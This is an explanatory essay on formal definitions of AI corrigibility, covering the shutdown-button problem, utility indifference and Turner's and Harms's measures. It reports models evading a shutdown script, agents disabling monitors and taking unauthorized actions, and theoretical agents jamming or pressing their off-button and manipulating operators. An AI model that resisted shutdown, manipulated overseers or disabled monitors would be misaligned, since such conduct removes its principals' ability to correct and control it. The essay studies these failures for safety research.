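# Formal measures of corrigibility: defining an AI's goal as preserving its principal's power to correct it

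## Corrigibility, the principal and the shutdown button

An AI system is corrigible when it lets the people it answers to correct it, change it or shut it down, and does not manipulate them. Those people are its principal, which may be one person or a group, such as a developer or a company. The term came into AI research in October 2014, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, released a paper on the subject. MIRI described it as a new problem area in the accompanying announcement, *New paper* (2014). *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) lists four requirements for a corrigible system. It should tolerate, and preferably assist, attempts to alter it or turn it off. It should not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair safety measures that break, or at least report the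 damage. And it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it even as it rewrites itself or builds new systems.

Programmers can stop ordinary software and edit it, but a system that can plan might resist. An agent with a goal will usually achieve more of it by continuing to pursue it, so it would count both being shut down and having its goal changed as losses. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", and adds that the two threats are much the same, because a shutdown is an extreme change of goal and changing an agent's goal amounts to replacing it with a different agent.

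Researchers dispute how far this applies to real systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human wishes, and that survival may serve one goal without serving the whole set. The experimental evidence is also mixed. In a study that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. Three models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, got around the script in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind spelled out to three models how to comply, the resistance disappeared, so much of it was probably confusion about which instruction took priority. This is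 reassuring about those models but less relevant to the original argument, which concerns an agent that understands the instruction and calculates that it does better by evading it.

### The three-step problem

A policy is a rule that determines what an agent does in each situation it may face. A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, each weighted by the probability of its outcome given the action. For example, an action with an equal chance of yielding 10 or 0 has an expected utility of 5. The agents in this literature mostly maximize expected utility, which means they take the action with the highest average.

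Soares and colleagues shrank the problem to three steps. First the AI acts. Then the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the AI observes which. Then the AI acts again, and may shut down or carry on. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, call it N, which is their first and possibly mistaken attempt to write down what they want. They have another, S, which favours shutting down. The task is to combine the two into a single function U that meets five desiderata:

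1. If the programmers press the button, U favours shutting down.
2. U gives the agent no incentive to prevent the press.
3. U gives the agent no incentive to press the button itself, or to cause the press in some other way.
4. U favours building subagents and successors only insofar as they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes N.

The obvious combination is to use N if nobody presses the button and S if somebody does. Take an agent that makes paperclips, the field's stock example of a harmless-sounding goal. It gets one point per paperclip if nobody presses. If somebody presses, it gets 100 points for shutting down and nothing for carrying on. Suppose the programmers will press with probability one half if the agent leaves the button alone, and that the agent could instead spend its first step jamming the button, which costs it ten paperclips, or pressing it. Its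 choice depends on how many paperclips it could make:

| First action | If 1,000 paperclips are possible | If 20 paperclips are possible |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 100 = 550 | 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 100 = 60 |
| Jam the button | 990 | 10 |
| Press the button | 100 | 100 |

The agent jams the button when paperclips are plentiful and presses it itself when they are scarce. In both columns it would obey a press, because obeying earns 100 points and disobeying earns none. Making an agent obey the command is the easy part, but the agent also has an incentive to influence whether the command is given.

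Changing the shutdown payoff from 100 helps only if the new value falls within a narrow band. Soares and colleagues proved that an agent will take a given action that makes the press less likely, even at a loss of utility, if the shutdown payoff is low enough. It will do the same for an action that makes the press more likely if the payoff is high enough. In the first column of the table, the agent jams the button whenever the payoff is below 980 and presses it whenever the payoff is above 1,000. The safe band between them shrinks to nothing as the agent loses less utility by jamming. They thought too high a payoff could be very dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do harm to make the programmers press it. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) nonetheless proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down, so that if it gets hold of its off-button, it will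 simply push it. The paper argues that the worry about manipulation is not so serious.

The difficulty does not depend on paperclips or on these numbers. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proved three theorems showing that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the shutdown button being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. One condition is that the agent cares only about what follows from tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Thorstad replies with the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it has found in the street but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would go badly, and an agent that cares about human wishes may well prefer to comply once asked.

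That point is fair for agents whose goals are roughly right, but corrigibility was meant for agents whose goals are wrong. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximize people's inner satisfaction while remaining unsure what satisfies them. It would learn whether opiates or stimulants work better, but would still resist anyone who tried to turn it off to stop it from drugging people. They also rejected adding penalties for deception, because they wanted an agent with no reason to deceive its programmers. If an agent has such a reason and is penalized for whatever matches a written definition of deception, it has a reason to search for ways of misleading them that the definition misses.

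### Making both branches worth the same

If the agent meddles because one branch is worth more than the other, the natural remedy is to make them equally valuable. In the first column of the table, a shutdown payoff of 1,000 would do this. But the programmers would have to know that figure in advance, and it can change. For example, an agent that wins a lottery can make more paperclips, so it has a new reason to prevent the button from being pressed.

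Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already found a way to let the payoff adjust itself. His scenario has a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that turns on humanity. If the AI values being blown up exactly as much as a successful defection, it has no reason to go after the detonator. To arrange this, take all the possible worlds that share a history up to some chance event. In the worlds where the event happens, subtract their average utility and add the average utility of the worlds where it does not. Soares and colleagues applied the idea to the button. If nobody presses, U equals N. If somebody presses, U equals S plus a correction that depends on the agent's first action *a*:

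f(*a*) = E[N | no press; *a*] − E[S | press; *a*]

Here E stands for expected value. With 1,000 paperclips possible and the button left alone, the correction is 1,000 − 100 = 900, so that shutting down is worth 1,000, the same as carrying on. Jamming the button still costs ten paperclips and now buys nothing. With only 20 paperclips possible the correction is 20 − 100 = −80, shutting down is worth 20, and the agent gains nothing by pressing. It still shuts down when told to, because the correction is already fixed by the time it takes its second action. (The formula needs both branches to remain possible. Armstrong noted that if one of them has probability zero, the calculation divides zero by zero.)

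Soares and colleagues also proved that before the button is pressed, such an agent behaves exactly like one that maximizes N and believes nobody will ever press it. The worst faults they found follow from this behavior.

One weakness concerns what the agent builds. Suppose it is writing software to run heavy machinery, and leaving out the stop command saves effort worth a single paperclip. If somebody then presses the button, the machines keep running, and the result is worth, say, −10,000 under S instead of 100. The correction rises to 1,001 + 10,000 = 11,001, which brings the pressed branch to 1,001, so the agent leaves out the stop command. The correction cancels any damage measured by S, so the agent won't give up anything, however small, to keep its creations stoppable. The design therefore fails the fourth desideratum completely, and later designs add safety layers on top of indifference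 to repair this. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) found a similar weakness in a cruder version, where an agent might dismantle the button because its parts had some slight use elsewhere.

The other fault is that the agent has a reason to cause its own shutdown when things go badly. Suppose N gives the agent 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, half the worlds without a press are heads and half are tails, so its expectation is 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, every world without a press is a heads world, and its expectation is 10. So it builds the arm, even though the coin is still just as likely to land tails. Soares and colleagues call this managing the news. Such an agent would take wild gambles and arrange to be shut down in all but the best outcomes. If it could not reach the button, it might commit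 itself to doing something destructive after each bad outcome, so that the programmers would press it. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an entry on an explainer site, describes a related problem. An agent that gives the no-press branch a fixed weight of 75% will buy a lottery ticket, resolve to press the button if the ticket loses, and behave as though it had a 75% chance of winning.

One attempted repair uses a causal diagram, in which each quantity is a node with arrows to the quantities it directly affects. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) draws the shutdown problem as a chain in which the AI's first decision affects the human's request, which affects the AI's second decision, which affects whether the AI shuts down, which affects the human's utility. Intervening on a node means setting its value directly and ignoring the arrows into it. Under causal indifference, which Jessica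 Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent scores each policy once with the request set by intervention to "shut down" and once with it set to "carry on", then adds the two scores. The agent cannot gain by influencing the request, and it keeps its subagents stoppable because it must do well in both cases.

It also has no reason to keep the human well informed. Carey and Everitt give a small model in which manipulating the operator raises the agent's ordinary reward. Both utility-indifferent and causally indifferent agents manipulate the operator first, then obey whatever request results. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, lower than if the system had shut down.

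Soares and colleagues also left open two problems that have little to do with the balancing trick. First, "shut down" is hard to define for a system halfway through constructing a building, where cutting power to the cranes may hurt bystanders and dismantling the structure keeps some of the system running for days. Second, the fourth and fifth desiderata conflict, so somebody has to decide how much normal work the agent should sacrifice to stay stoppable. Staying stoppable shouldn't take absolute priority, because the agent would then spend its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

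Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proved that no single reward, summed over time with later rewards discounted, can satisfy all five desiderata across a class of environments in which the agent can switch itself off, overwrite its own reward, and reach catastrophes that the reward wrongly scores as good. Nayebi instead uses five ranked utilities, with deference to the human at the top and the task at the bottom. Hudson keeps a single reward but makes the agent consider only its current action, so Nayebi's theorem does not apply. The agent may refuse any correction without penalty. Whether or not it accepts, it receives the reward its action would have earned had it refused, and accepting adds a small bonus. Hudson proves that this meets every desideratum except the fourth, and offers an extension for that one. In a test on coding tasks solvable only by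 cheating, three language models were able to disable the monitor watching them. They did so in 73% of runs when told to pass the tests, and in 1% when told to pursue the transformed goal.

### From the button to the principal

An agent can pass every test of the shutdown button and still leave the human with no real control. Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot whose user may or may not enjoy talking to it. One possible policy manipulates the user into making the wrong request, then does the opposite of what the user requested. The chatbot therefore shuts down exactly when the user would truly have wanted it to. But if the user had cared only about being obeyed, the same policy would have given them a utility of −1, while a plain shutdown would have given them 0.

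That last step is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have followed if one thing in a case had been different and everything else had stayed the same. Control seems to be entirely counterfactual. Whether a principal is in control depends on what would have happened had the principal wanted something else, and a record of what did happen isn't enough to determine that. The measures that follow therefore score the agent by how far its principal is in control, rather than by whether it obeys one button. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target for Reliable FMs* (2025) even proposes foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI products, whose only objective is to empower a designated principal to guide and correct them.

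But "in control" is a vague phrase, and an agent that maximizes something will maximize whatever the phrase turns out to mean in practice, so a formula is desirable. A formula can be tested on a toy case. If it gives the highest score to an agent that deceives its principal, it is wrong, and finding that out takes an afternoon. The coin and little arm examples exposed flaws in utility indifference this way. In his overview *0. CAST*, Max Harms claims a better answer to the button problem than he has seen elsewhere, but he also says that his formula almost certainly fails to capture what he means by corrigibility.

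Several of the formulas borrow a quantity from information theory. The uncertainty in a variable X, measured in bits, is H(X) = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, summed over the probabilities *p* of its possible values. The mutual information between X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces that uncertainty:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

A switch with four equally likely settings carries two bits of uncertainty. If each setting produces a different outcome, anyone who sees the outcome knows the setting, so the switch and the outcome share two bits. If a fault makes the settings work in pairs, so that only two outcomes can occur, they share one bit. If the wire is cut, they share none. When the switch stands for a principal's choices and the outcome for the later state of the world, the number of shared bits roughly measures how much the principal's choices matter.

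Some proposals measure the information that the principal's actions carry into the future. Others compare how well the principal could pursue various goals with the AI on and off, or count the outcomes the principal could bring about. Harms's proposal measures the causal influence of the principal's values on the world.

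## Power to change the AI or power over the world

While an AI is running, its principal can have two kinds of power. Narrow correctability is the power to change or stop the AI and to undo what it has done. Broad empowerment is the principal's power to get what they want in the world, whether or not the AI is involved. A person who can reprogram a thermostat at will has complete narrow power over it but hardly any broad power. If a machine that nobody can switch off makes a person rich and healthy, that person has a lot of broad power but hardly any narrow power over the machine.

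Formulas for corrigibility differ widely in which power they score. At the narrow end, *Simplifying Corrigibility* treats corrigibility as merely not resisting changes to one's goals. It argues that only this part is hard to express as a ranking of end states, and that designers can write the other things they want into the utility function as ordinary goals. Carey and Everitt ask for somewhat more. Their condition, shutdown instructability, requires that the agent not inappropriately influence the human's decision to disengage and that it follow the human's instructions fully. They show that this implies appropriate shutdown behavior, preserves the human's autonomy and avoids harm to the user. At the broad end, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) gives the AI the objective of a fair aggregate of power across a population and over time. An AI pursuing that objective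 should let people correct it without a separate requirement to do so.

### Bits of control over the AI's policy

A clear example of a narrow measure comes from the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2021), in *Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. He imagines a game in which a human and an AI can change each other's policies as well as the world. Fixed rules of the environment, which neither player controls, settle which new policies result from their moves. Policy-modification corrigibility is the most information that the human's policy now could carry into the AI's policy at some later time *n*:

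C = max over *p* of I(human's policy now; AI's policy at time *n*)

The calculation takes the current state and the AI's current policy as given. Here *p* assigns a probability to each policy that the human is mentally capable of devising and following. The formula uses whichever probabilities give the largest result, and these need not match how likely the human is to follow each policy.

If the human's choices reliably determine which policy the AI ends up with, the score is the base-2 logarithm of the number of policies the human can put in place, including the existing one if they can choose to keep it. With two possible results, the score is 1 bit, the maximum, which occurs when both are equally likely; probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would give only 0.47. With four possible results, the score is 2 bits. With only one, it is 0, even if that result is a correction that goes through whatever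 the human does. Such a compulsory update might be excellent, but it scores the same as a lockout because the human has no say in it.

The score also depends on the human and the interface. The same AI scores higher with a human who can think of more ways to change it. If the interface lets the human alter one binary setting per turn, the score is at most 1 bit after one turn and 10 bits after ten.

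The measure counts only changes to the AI's policy, and an AI can change its behavior without changing its policy. Turner points out that an AI that jumps left whenever the human jumps left gets little credit, because its policy of copying the human stays the same. By the same logic, a servant whose rule is to follow every order scores zero if nobody can change the rule. That score is defensible as a measure of correctability, since nobody could fix a fault in the rule, though it seems harsh as a measure of obedience.

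Turner's worked example is a room with blue walls, which the players can paint red or keep blue. On the first turn only the AI's action matters, and after that both players' actions do. The human can make a casual attempt at a color, insist on one, or type a new policy for the AI into a terminal. The AI can do nothing, switch the terminal off or on, or push for a color by persuasion, manipulation or force. Persuasion defeats a casual attempt but not an insistent one. Manipulation succeeds with some fixed probability, and when it does it overrides the human's painting and any reprogramming. Force always succeeds. In a simplified version, where the human has one turn at the terminal and must install one of two new policies, the scores are:

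| What the AI does | What happens to the reprogramming | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | It goes through | 1 bit |
| Persuades the human to want red walls | It goes through if the human holds firm | 1 bit |
| Manipulates, with a 50% chance of success | It fails half the time | 0.5 bits |
| Forces a color every turn | It always fails | 0 bits |
| Disables the terminal beforehand | The human cannot attempt it | 0 bits |

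Persuasion doesn't lower the score, because the human can still choose policies that ignore it. Manipulation lowers the score by half a bit, because half the time the AI's later policy reveals exactly what the human chose, and the other half it reveals nothing. Turner adds that an AI with almost any goal concerning only the state of the room will force one color or the other, and so score the minimum.

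These results depend on the choice of *n*. If the AI manipulates with the same 50% success rate every turn and the human keeps trying, the chance that all the human's attempts have failed after ten turns is 1 in 1,024. The score then returns to 0.999 bits, so a habitual manipulator looks almost perfectly corrigible over a long enough period. An AI that switches off the terminal while the human is typing also keeps its score, because that one change still goes through, even though the human can't make another.

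### Bad behavior that scores well

Turner himself gives several cases where the score is misleading. An AI that installs the opposite of whatever policy the human specifies gets the maximum score, since its new policy still reveals what the request was. With four policies, there are 24 ways to match each request to a different result. All of them score 2 bits, but only one always gives the human the policy they asked for. A human who knew the matching could request whichever policy leads to the one they want, but the formula doesn't require them to know it.

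The score is also high if the AI kills the human and then changes its policy exactly as the human had asked, because the correction succeeded and the formula doesn't account for the harm to them.

The measure also counts changes that make no practical difference. Ten switches that govern what the AI would do in situations that never arise allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 policies, or 10 bits, while a single switch between working and shutting down gives 1 bit. Turner answers that the problem disappears if the human can enter any AI policy, because an AI that steers them toward a subset of the changes then lowers its score. This is true, but the penalty may be small. If the human has all eleven switches and the AI takes away the only one that matters, the score falls from 11 bits to 10.

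A commenter on Turner's post made a similar objection with bigger numbers. Suppose there are 10³⁰ good policies and 10⁵⁰ bad ones. An AI that offers a free choice among the good ones scores about 100 bits, and one that offers only the bad ones scores about 166. The commenter suggested weighting changes by how much people would care about them. Another suggestion was to replace the sharp cutoff between policies a human can and can't think of with a penalty based on how hard each policy is to find and switch to, so that the human's death would at least lower the score.

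The pseudonymous reader tailcalled, who has a similar proposal, raised more objections in *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*. One is that designers can't put the measure into a utility function as it stands, because they would first have to fix *n* or add up the scores over time. They would also have to decide whether the AI should answer only to the human's starting policy or to later ones as well.

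In another objection, the AI locks the human in a box with a password-protected computer that gives full control over the AI's policy. The human is physically able to type the password, so a human policy that begins by typing it arguably counts as available, and the score is very high. But the human doesn't know the password, so in practice they have no control. It seems hard to define "available" in a way that excludes this case.

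The maximum over *p* creates a related problem. Since *p* can be any distribution, an AI can earn its score by responding only to policies that no human would adopt. For example, it could accept any change from a person who first enters its torture chamber. tailcalled expected an AI that maximizes the measure to look for arrangements like this. They also expected it to begin by accepting changes to irrelevant parts of its policy, because an important change might stop it from pursuing the score.

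Turner replied that these points were good but missed his purpose. He was trying to measure one aspect of corrigibility, and he edited the post to say it was not a proposed solution. He also warns in the post that the measure is not safe for a smart AI to optimize. This answers the objections about incentives and about fitting the measure into a utility function, but not the one about the password. A formula that gives a high score to a prisoner with a locked keyboard is a poor measurement even if nobody optimizes it.

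### How far the consequences reach

Harms also starts from the principal's power to correct the AI, but he wants that power to cover more than the AI's policy. In his English definition, a corrigible agent robustly acts to empower the principal to "freely fix flaws" in its structure, its thoughts, and its actions and their consequences. It should especially avoid creating problems that the principal did not foresee. "Structure" means things like hardware, memory and sensors. "Robustly" means that the agent keeps doing this even when damaged or defective. "Freely" means that nothing outside the principal is manipulating their values or controlling how they process information. A flaw is anything the principal considers worse than some alternative, so Bob fixes a flaw when he cleans his carpet, even if a world war breaks out meanwhile.

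The definition handles Turner's hard cases better than the count of bits does. A principal can't freely fix anything if they are dead or their requests come out reversed, and changing what the AI would do in impossible situations doesn't fix any actual flaw. But this is still a definition in words, and it depends on how far "consequences" extends. Harms defines an action's consequences as the parts of the world that a different action would have changed, and he counts doing nothing as an action.

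*Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) gives the example of an agent that notices an open refrigerator door. The agent did not open the door and has no instructions about it. If the principal wants the door open, closing it does little harm, because they can warm the food up later. If somebody left it open by mistake and the agent leaves it that way, the food may spoil, and the principal will have no way to correct the agent's error. So the agent closes the door and tells the principal, in case their reason for having it open is urgent. In this example, failing to interfere with something the agent had never touched would count as the agent's error.

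In another of their examples, the principal tells the agent to draw pictures of cats, and the agent treats the order as an attempt to correct its mistake of not drawing cats. This derives obedience from correctability, but it makes every possible order a correction, so the power to correct the AI includes the power to have it do anything it can do.

In *Open Corrigibility Questions*, Harms (2024) observes that nearly everything in an AI's lightcone, the region of space and time it could affect, seems to be a consequence of its actions, because the AI could have acted in a way that changed it. He asks whether a request to be able to correct the AI's actions is therefore, in practice, a request for general empowerment. He also asks whether it matters that the request is limited to the AI's actions, or whether the broader goal would have equally good results. He leaves both questions open. The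 first becomes more pressing as the AI becomes more capable. A weak system could have closed a refrigerator, but a very powerful one could perhaps have cured a disease or stopped a war, and its principal would then need to be able to correct the disease and the war too.

A different baseline would narrow the definition again. Harms considers a robot on a grid where a human is walking. If the robot never leaves its starting square, it arguably isn't obstructing the human, who is no worse off than if the robot's body were there with no AI in it. By that standard, the AI didn't cause the food to spoil. But an AI that cares only about undoing its own effects in this sense has no reason to close the refrigerator or mention a fire it didn't start.

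Harms also argues that narrow control depends on something broader, since a shutdown button is of little use to a principal who is dead or badly misinformed. To keep the principal in real control of the button, the agent has to give them relevant information, look after the controls and accept repairs to its own mind. An agent that is merely indifferent to the button might still release a bioweapon to stop people from interfering with its plans in other ways. This is a good argument for keeping the principal alive, informed and able to reach the controls, but a weaker one for giving them power over things like refrigerators.

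### An unstoppable benefactor and a correctable nuisance

Turner describes an AI that greatly increases people's ability to pursue their goals and lets them determine their own future, but that nobody can correct. Its policy-modification score is 0, while any sensible measure of broad empowerment would rate it highly. Turner thinks it would be odd to call such an AI incorrigible, although it literally is. He ultimately cares about non-obstruction, the condition that switching an AI on should not leave people less able to pursue their goals, and he sees corrigibility as a means to that. He would still build an AI that people can modify, because it is hard to know in advance that an uncorrectable one will be so benign.

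In the other case, an AI hurts one random person each day, does nothing else, and lets people shut it off or modify it whenever they like. If they can give it any of four policies, it scores 2 bits on the narrow measure. A broad measure might give it some credit, because the power to turn a harmful machine into a useful one is worth having. But if all four policies are useless, the AI still scores 2 bits on the narrow measure while adding nothing to anyone's broader power. Nayebi proved the closely related result that corrigibility and net benefit to humans are logically independent in general, so an agent can respond to every human intervention and still do harm, or ignore them all and still do good on balance.

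Speed complicates the second case. Turner notes that an AI with no inclination to resist correction might still act too fast for anyone to correct it in time, and concludes that corrigibility isn't always enough to protect people. Harms would call an AI that routinely acts too fast to correct incorrigible. They agree about the danger, but a measure of corrigibility as Harms uses the term has to account for how quickly a correction takes effect, and Turner's formula does so only through the choice of *n*.

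A designer who chooses the narrow target therefore relies heavily on the principal to notice the harm, know what to change and want to change it. Hudson warns that people can use corrigibility to change an AI's goal from one that benefits society to one that serves private interests, and urges care over who may update the AI and which updates they may make. Potham and Harms give an extreme example in which the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and offers accurate history instead. They classify the refusal as a failure of corrigibility, because the agent is pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it. Most of their remedies apply to people, such as certification for principals, audits and legal liability. They also propose technical limits on certain harmful actions whatever the principal commands, which is in tension with an AI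 whose only objective is to defer.

The broad target, power over the world, requires less of the principal but makes mistakes in the formula harder to fix. It includes power over the AI, but the AI can trade that power against other kinds. Suppose the principal's control over the AI's policy is worth 2 bits, and the AI could give them 5 more bits of control over other things by making itself unalterable. If these choices are independent, the bits add up, so the AI makes itself unalterable because this raises the total by 3 bits. Under a broad target, the AI may also have reason to gather resources for the principal at other people's expense.

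An AI that maximizes its principal's broad power has a reason to refuse an order to shut down for good, because a principal can usually do more with a capable AI than without one. Harms thinks a corrigible agent should ultimately obey commands that predictably disempower the principal, but he lists as an open question whether his own formula captures this.

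## Comparing what the principal can achieve with the AI on and off

Turner's condition of non-obstruction requires only that people be at least as able to pursue their goals with an AI as without it. Exceeding this minimum doesn't satisfy the condition any better, so the condition gives an AI no reason to refuse a shutdown order merely because its principal could do more with the AI's help.

A goal here is a payoff function, which assigns a number to each way events could turn out. Let pol(P) be the plan a person would follow if they had goal P, such as painting the walls blue. The person's attainable utility for P is the average payoff of that plan, given how the AI behaves. If blue walls pay 1, anything else pays 0, and the plan works seven times in ten, the attainable utility is 0.7. Writing V_P for this quantity, an AI is non-obstructive with respect to a set of goals S if

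V_P(on) ≥ V_P(off) for every goal P in S

The difference between the two sides is the AI's impact on goal P. Turner allows a very small shortfall, so that trivial losses don't count, and he counts payoffs over a limited period, such as a year. He also excludes silly goals, because switching on any AI would obstruct the goal that no AI is ever switched on.

The plan pol(P) is what the person would do with the knowledge they have. This deals with the prisoner whose password-protected computer gave a high score on Turner's other measure. The prisoner doesn't know the password, so their plan wouldn't include typing it, and their attainable utility is low. But calculating V_P requires predicting how people would pursue goals they don't have, so Turner offers non-obstruction as a way to think about AI designs, not as a rule for an AI to follow.

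### Donuts, dogs and pancakes

Turner illustrates the condition with a small game. A human decides whether to switch on an AI. If the AI stays off, the human can choose donuts or dogs but has no way to get pancakes. If it is on, the AI chooses among all three. Suppose each goal pays 1 for one of these outcomes and 0 for the others. The human's attainable utilities are then:

| The human's goal | AI off | AI that forces pancakes | AI that forces donuts | AI that serves what is asked |
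|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancakes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Donuts | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dogs | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The AI that forces pancakes obstructs two of the three goals, although it is the best possible AI for somebody who wants pancakes. The AI that forces donuts obstructs only the goal of dogs, since the principal couldn't get pancakes with the AI off either. The last AI obstructs none of the three goals.

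The last AI is impossible in Turner's version of the game. The human makes no further move after switching the AI on, so a fixed policy leads to the same outcome whatever the human wanted, and every such policy obstructs a human with at least one of the possible goals. The human's goal and the outcome therefore share no information. If the human can state one of three equally likely goals and the AI serves it, the goal and its outcome share log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.58.

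The table also shows how much the result depends on S. If S contains only pancakes and donuts, the AI that forces donuts passes, even though the human has no say in what happens.

### Alignment with many goals at once

Turner argues that the benefits of corrigibility are a form of alignment. If designers could write down exactly what people want, they could build an AI that pursues it and wouldn't need to correct it. They can't, so they should want an AI that would produce acceptable results for many goals people might have. Letting people correct the AI is one way to achieve this. A human knows more about their own goal than the AI does, so a human who can change the AI is likely to steer it toward that goal, whatever it is.

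He pictures attainable utility as a landscape, with possible goals along the ground and the height showing how well people could achieve each one. A powerful paperclip maximizer produces a tall spike at paperclips and flattens everything else. He suspects that most goals would have a similar effect if pursued to the limit, which makes it dangerous to get the goal slightly wrong. A non-obstructive AI keeps the landscape at least as high everywhere in S as it would be with the AI off, so it can't lower people's average attainable utility over S, however the goals are weighted. But an AI that improves the average can still be obstructive, because it could raise attainable utility by 10 for one goal and lower it by 1 for another.

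Manipulation counts only through its effects. If a shopper asks an AI for advice and ends up with blue shoes no matter which shoes they first wanted, the AI has lowered their attainable utility for most preferences about shoes. Turner considers this focus on effects an advantage because he doubts that anyone has a crisp definition of manipulation.

Neither corrigibility nor non-obstruction guarantees the other. In the game, an AI that accepts corrections but acts too fast to receive any would serve pancakes before the human could ask for dogs, so its column would match that of the AI that forces pancakes.

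Conversely, Turner imagines an AI that hides where nobody can find it, replaces the little energy it uses, and destroys itself once people have built a friendly AI. Nobody can correct this AI, but it doesn't make any ordinary goal harder to achieve. Turner thinks this is fine, because what matters is whether switching the AI on makes anyone's goals harder to achieve.

Non-obstruction is also a low standard, which even a rock meets. One reader objected that corrigibility offers more than this, because people can keep correcting a slow enough AI until it actively helps them. Turner agreed that something like this is probably true, given further conditions on how capable the people are and which goals are in S. I think his agreement matters because it means corrigibility can have benefits beyond non-obstruction, the property he used to explain it.

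### Preserving the agent's own options

Turner had earlier used attainable utility in a training method, but there it was the agent's own. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, began with the problem that designers often give an agent the wrong reward. They can correct it later, but by then the agent may have broken the factory's equipment. Attainable utility preservation subtracts a penalty for actions that change how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals, which the designers can generate at random:

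R_AUP(*s*, *a*) = R(*s*, *a*) − λ × Σ |Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅)| / Σ Q_i(*s*, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, *s* is the current state, *a* is an action and ∅ is doing nothing. Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent could collect for auxiliary goal *i* by taking action *a* and then pursuing that goal as well as possible. The sums run over the auxiliary goals, and λ sets how severe the penalty is.

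Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 10 and 20 if the agent does nothing. Permanently pushing a crate into a corner would change these values to 6, 10 and 14. The changes add up to 10, a quarter of the original total of 40, so with λ at 0.67 the penalty is about 0.17. Seizing a power station might double all three values. The changes would then add up to 40, and the penalty would be 0.67.

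The formula penalizes gains as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that disables the switch becomes better able to pursue nearly every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

Penalizing changes in the agent's own options differs from protecting the human's attainable utility. Suppose the agent locks a person in a room and keeps the key. Because it can unlock the door at any time, its own options hardly change and the penalty is tiny, even though the person can no longer do much. If the agent instead gave its tools to the person, it would be penalized for the options it lost, however much the person gained. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same distinction between preserving an agent's options and preventing harm to somebody in its care.

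Turner's case for the indirect method rests on the conjecture that AIs with bad goals cause catastrophes mainly by gaining power. If so, an agent that gains little power will leave people's options mostly intact. The locked room is a small counterexample to this, though not a catastrophe. Turner also accepts that the penalty would hold back a well-meaning agent, which might need a lot of power to stop a dangerous one.

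The first tests used five gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms in which an agent moves one square at a time. The agents had 30 random auxiliary goals, and the best outcome in each room avoided a particular side effect:

| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary agent | Penalty for losses only | Full penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Bumping into a person | Fails | Passes | Passes |
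| Disabling the off-switch | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back to be destroyed | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A simpler version, which compared only the next step, also disabled the off-switch. For example, an auxiliary goal might give a reward of 1 for each step the agent stays on, discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. Disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. Doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The difference is only 1, even though disabling the switch keeps the agent on and continued inaction leads to shutdown. The agent with the full penalty avoided this mistake by simulating several steps of inaction after each candidate action.

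*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports a later, larger test in SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states. Patterns of cells grow and die around the agent. The test used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. On the task with randomly appearing cells, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward with 39% of its side effects. On another task it removed only a quarter of the side effects, and on a third it earned less reward than the ordinary agent while still causing 63% of the side effects. With a heavy enough penalty, the agent stopped moving.

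These experiments are now mainly of historical interest, but others have reused the idea. Nayebi includes a version of it as one of his five ranked utilities. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the agent's attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers, which makes the method practical for language models.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers have studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly at evaluation time. One evaluation, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), gave 11 frontier models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. The agent took an unauthorized action, such as changing the wrong item or contacting the wrong person, in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of runs that achieved the user's goal. The test compares actions with what the user authorized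 and doesn't calculate anyone's attainable utility, so it doesn't address what would have happened otherwise.

### What would have happened otherwise

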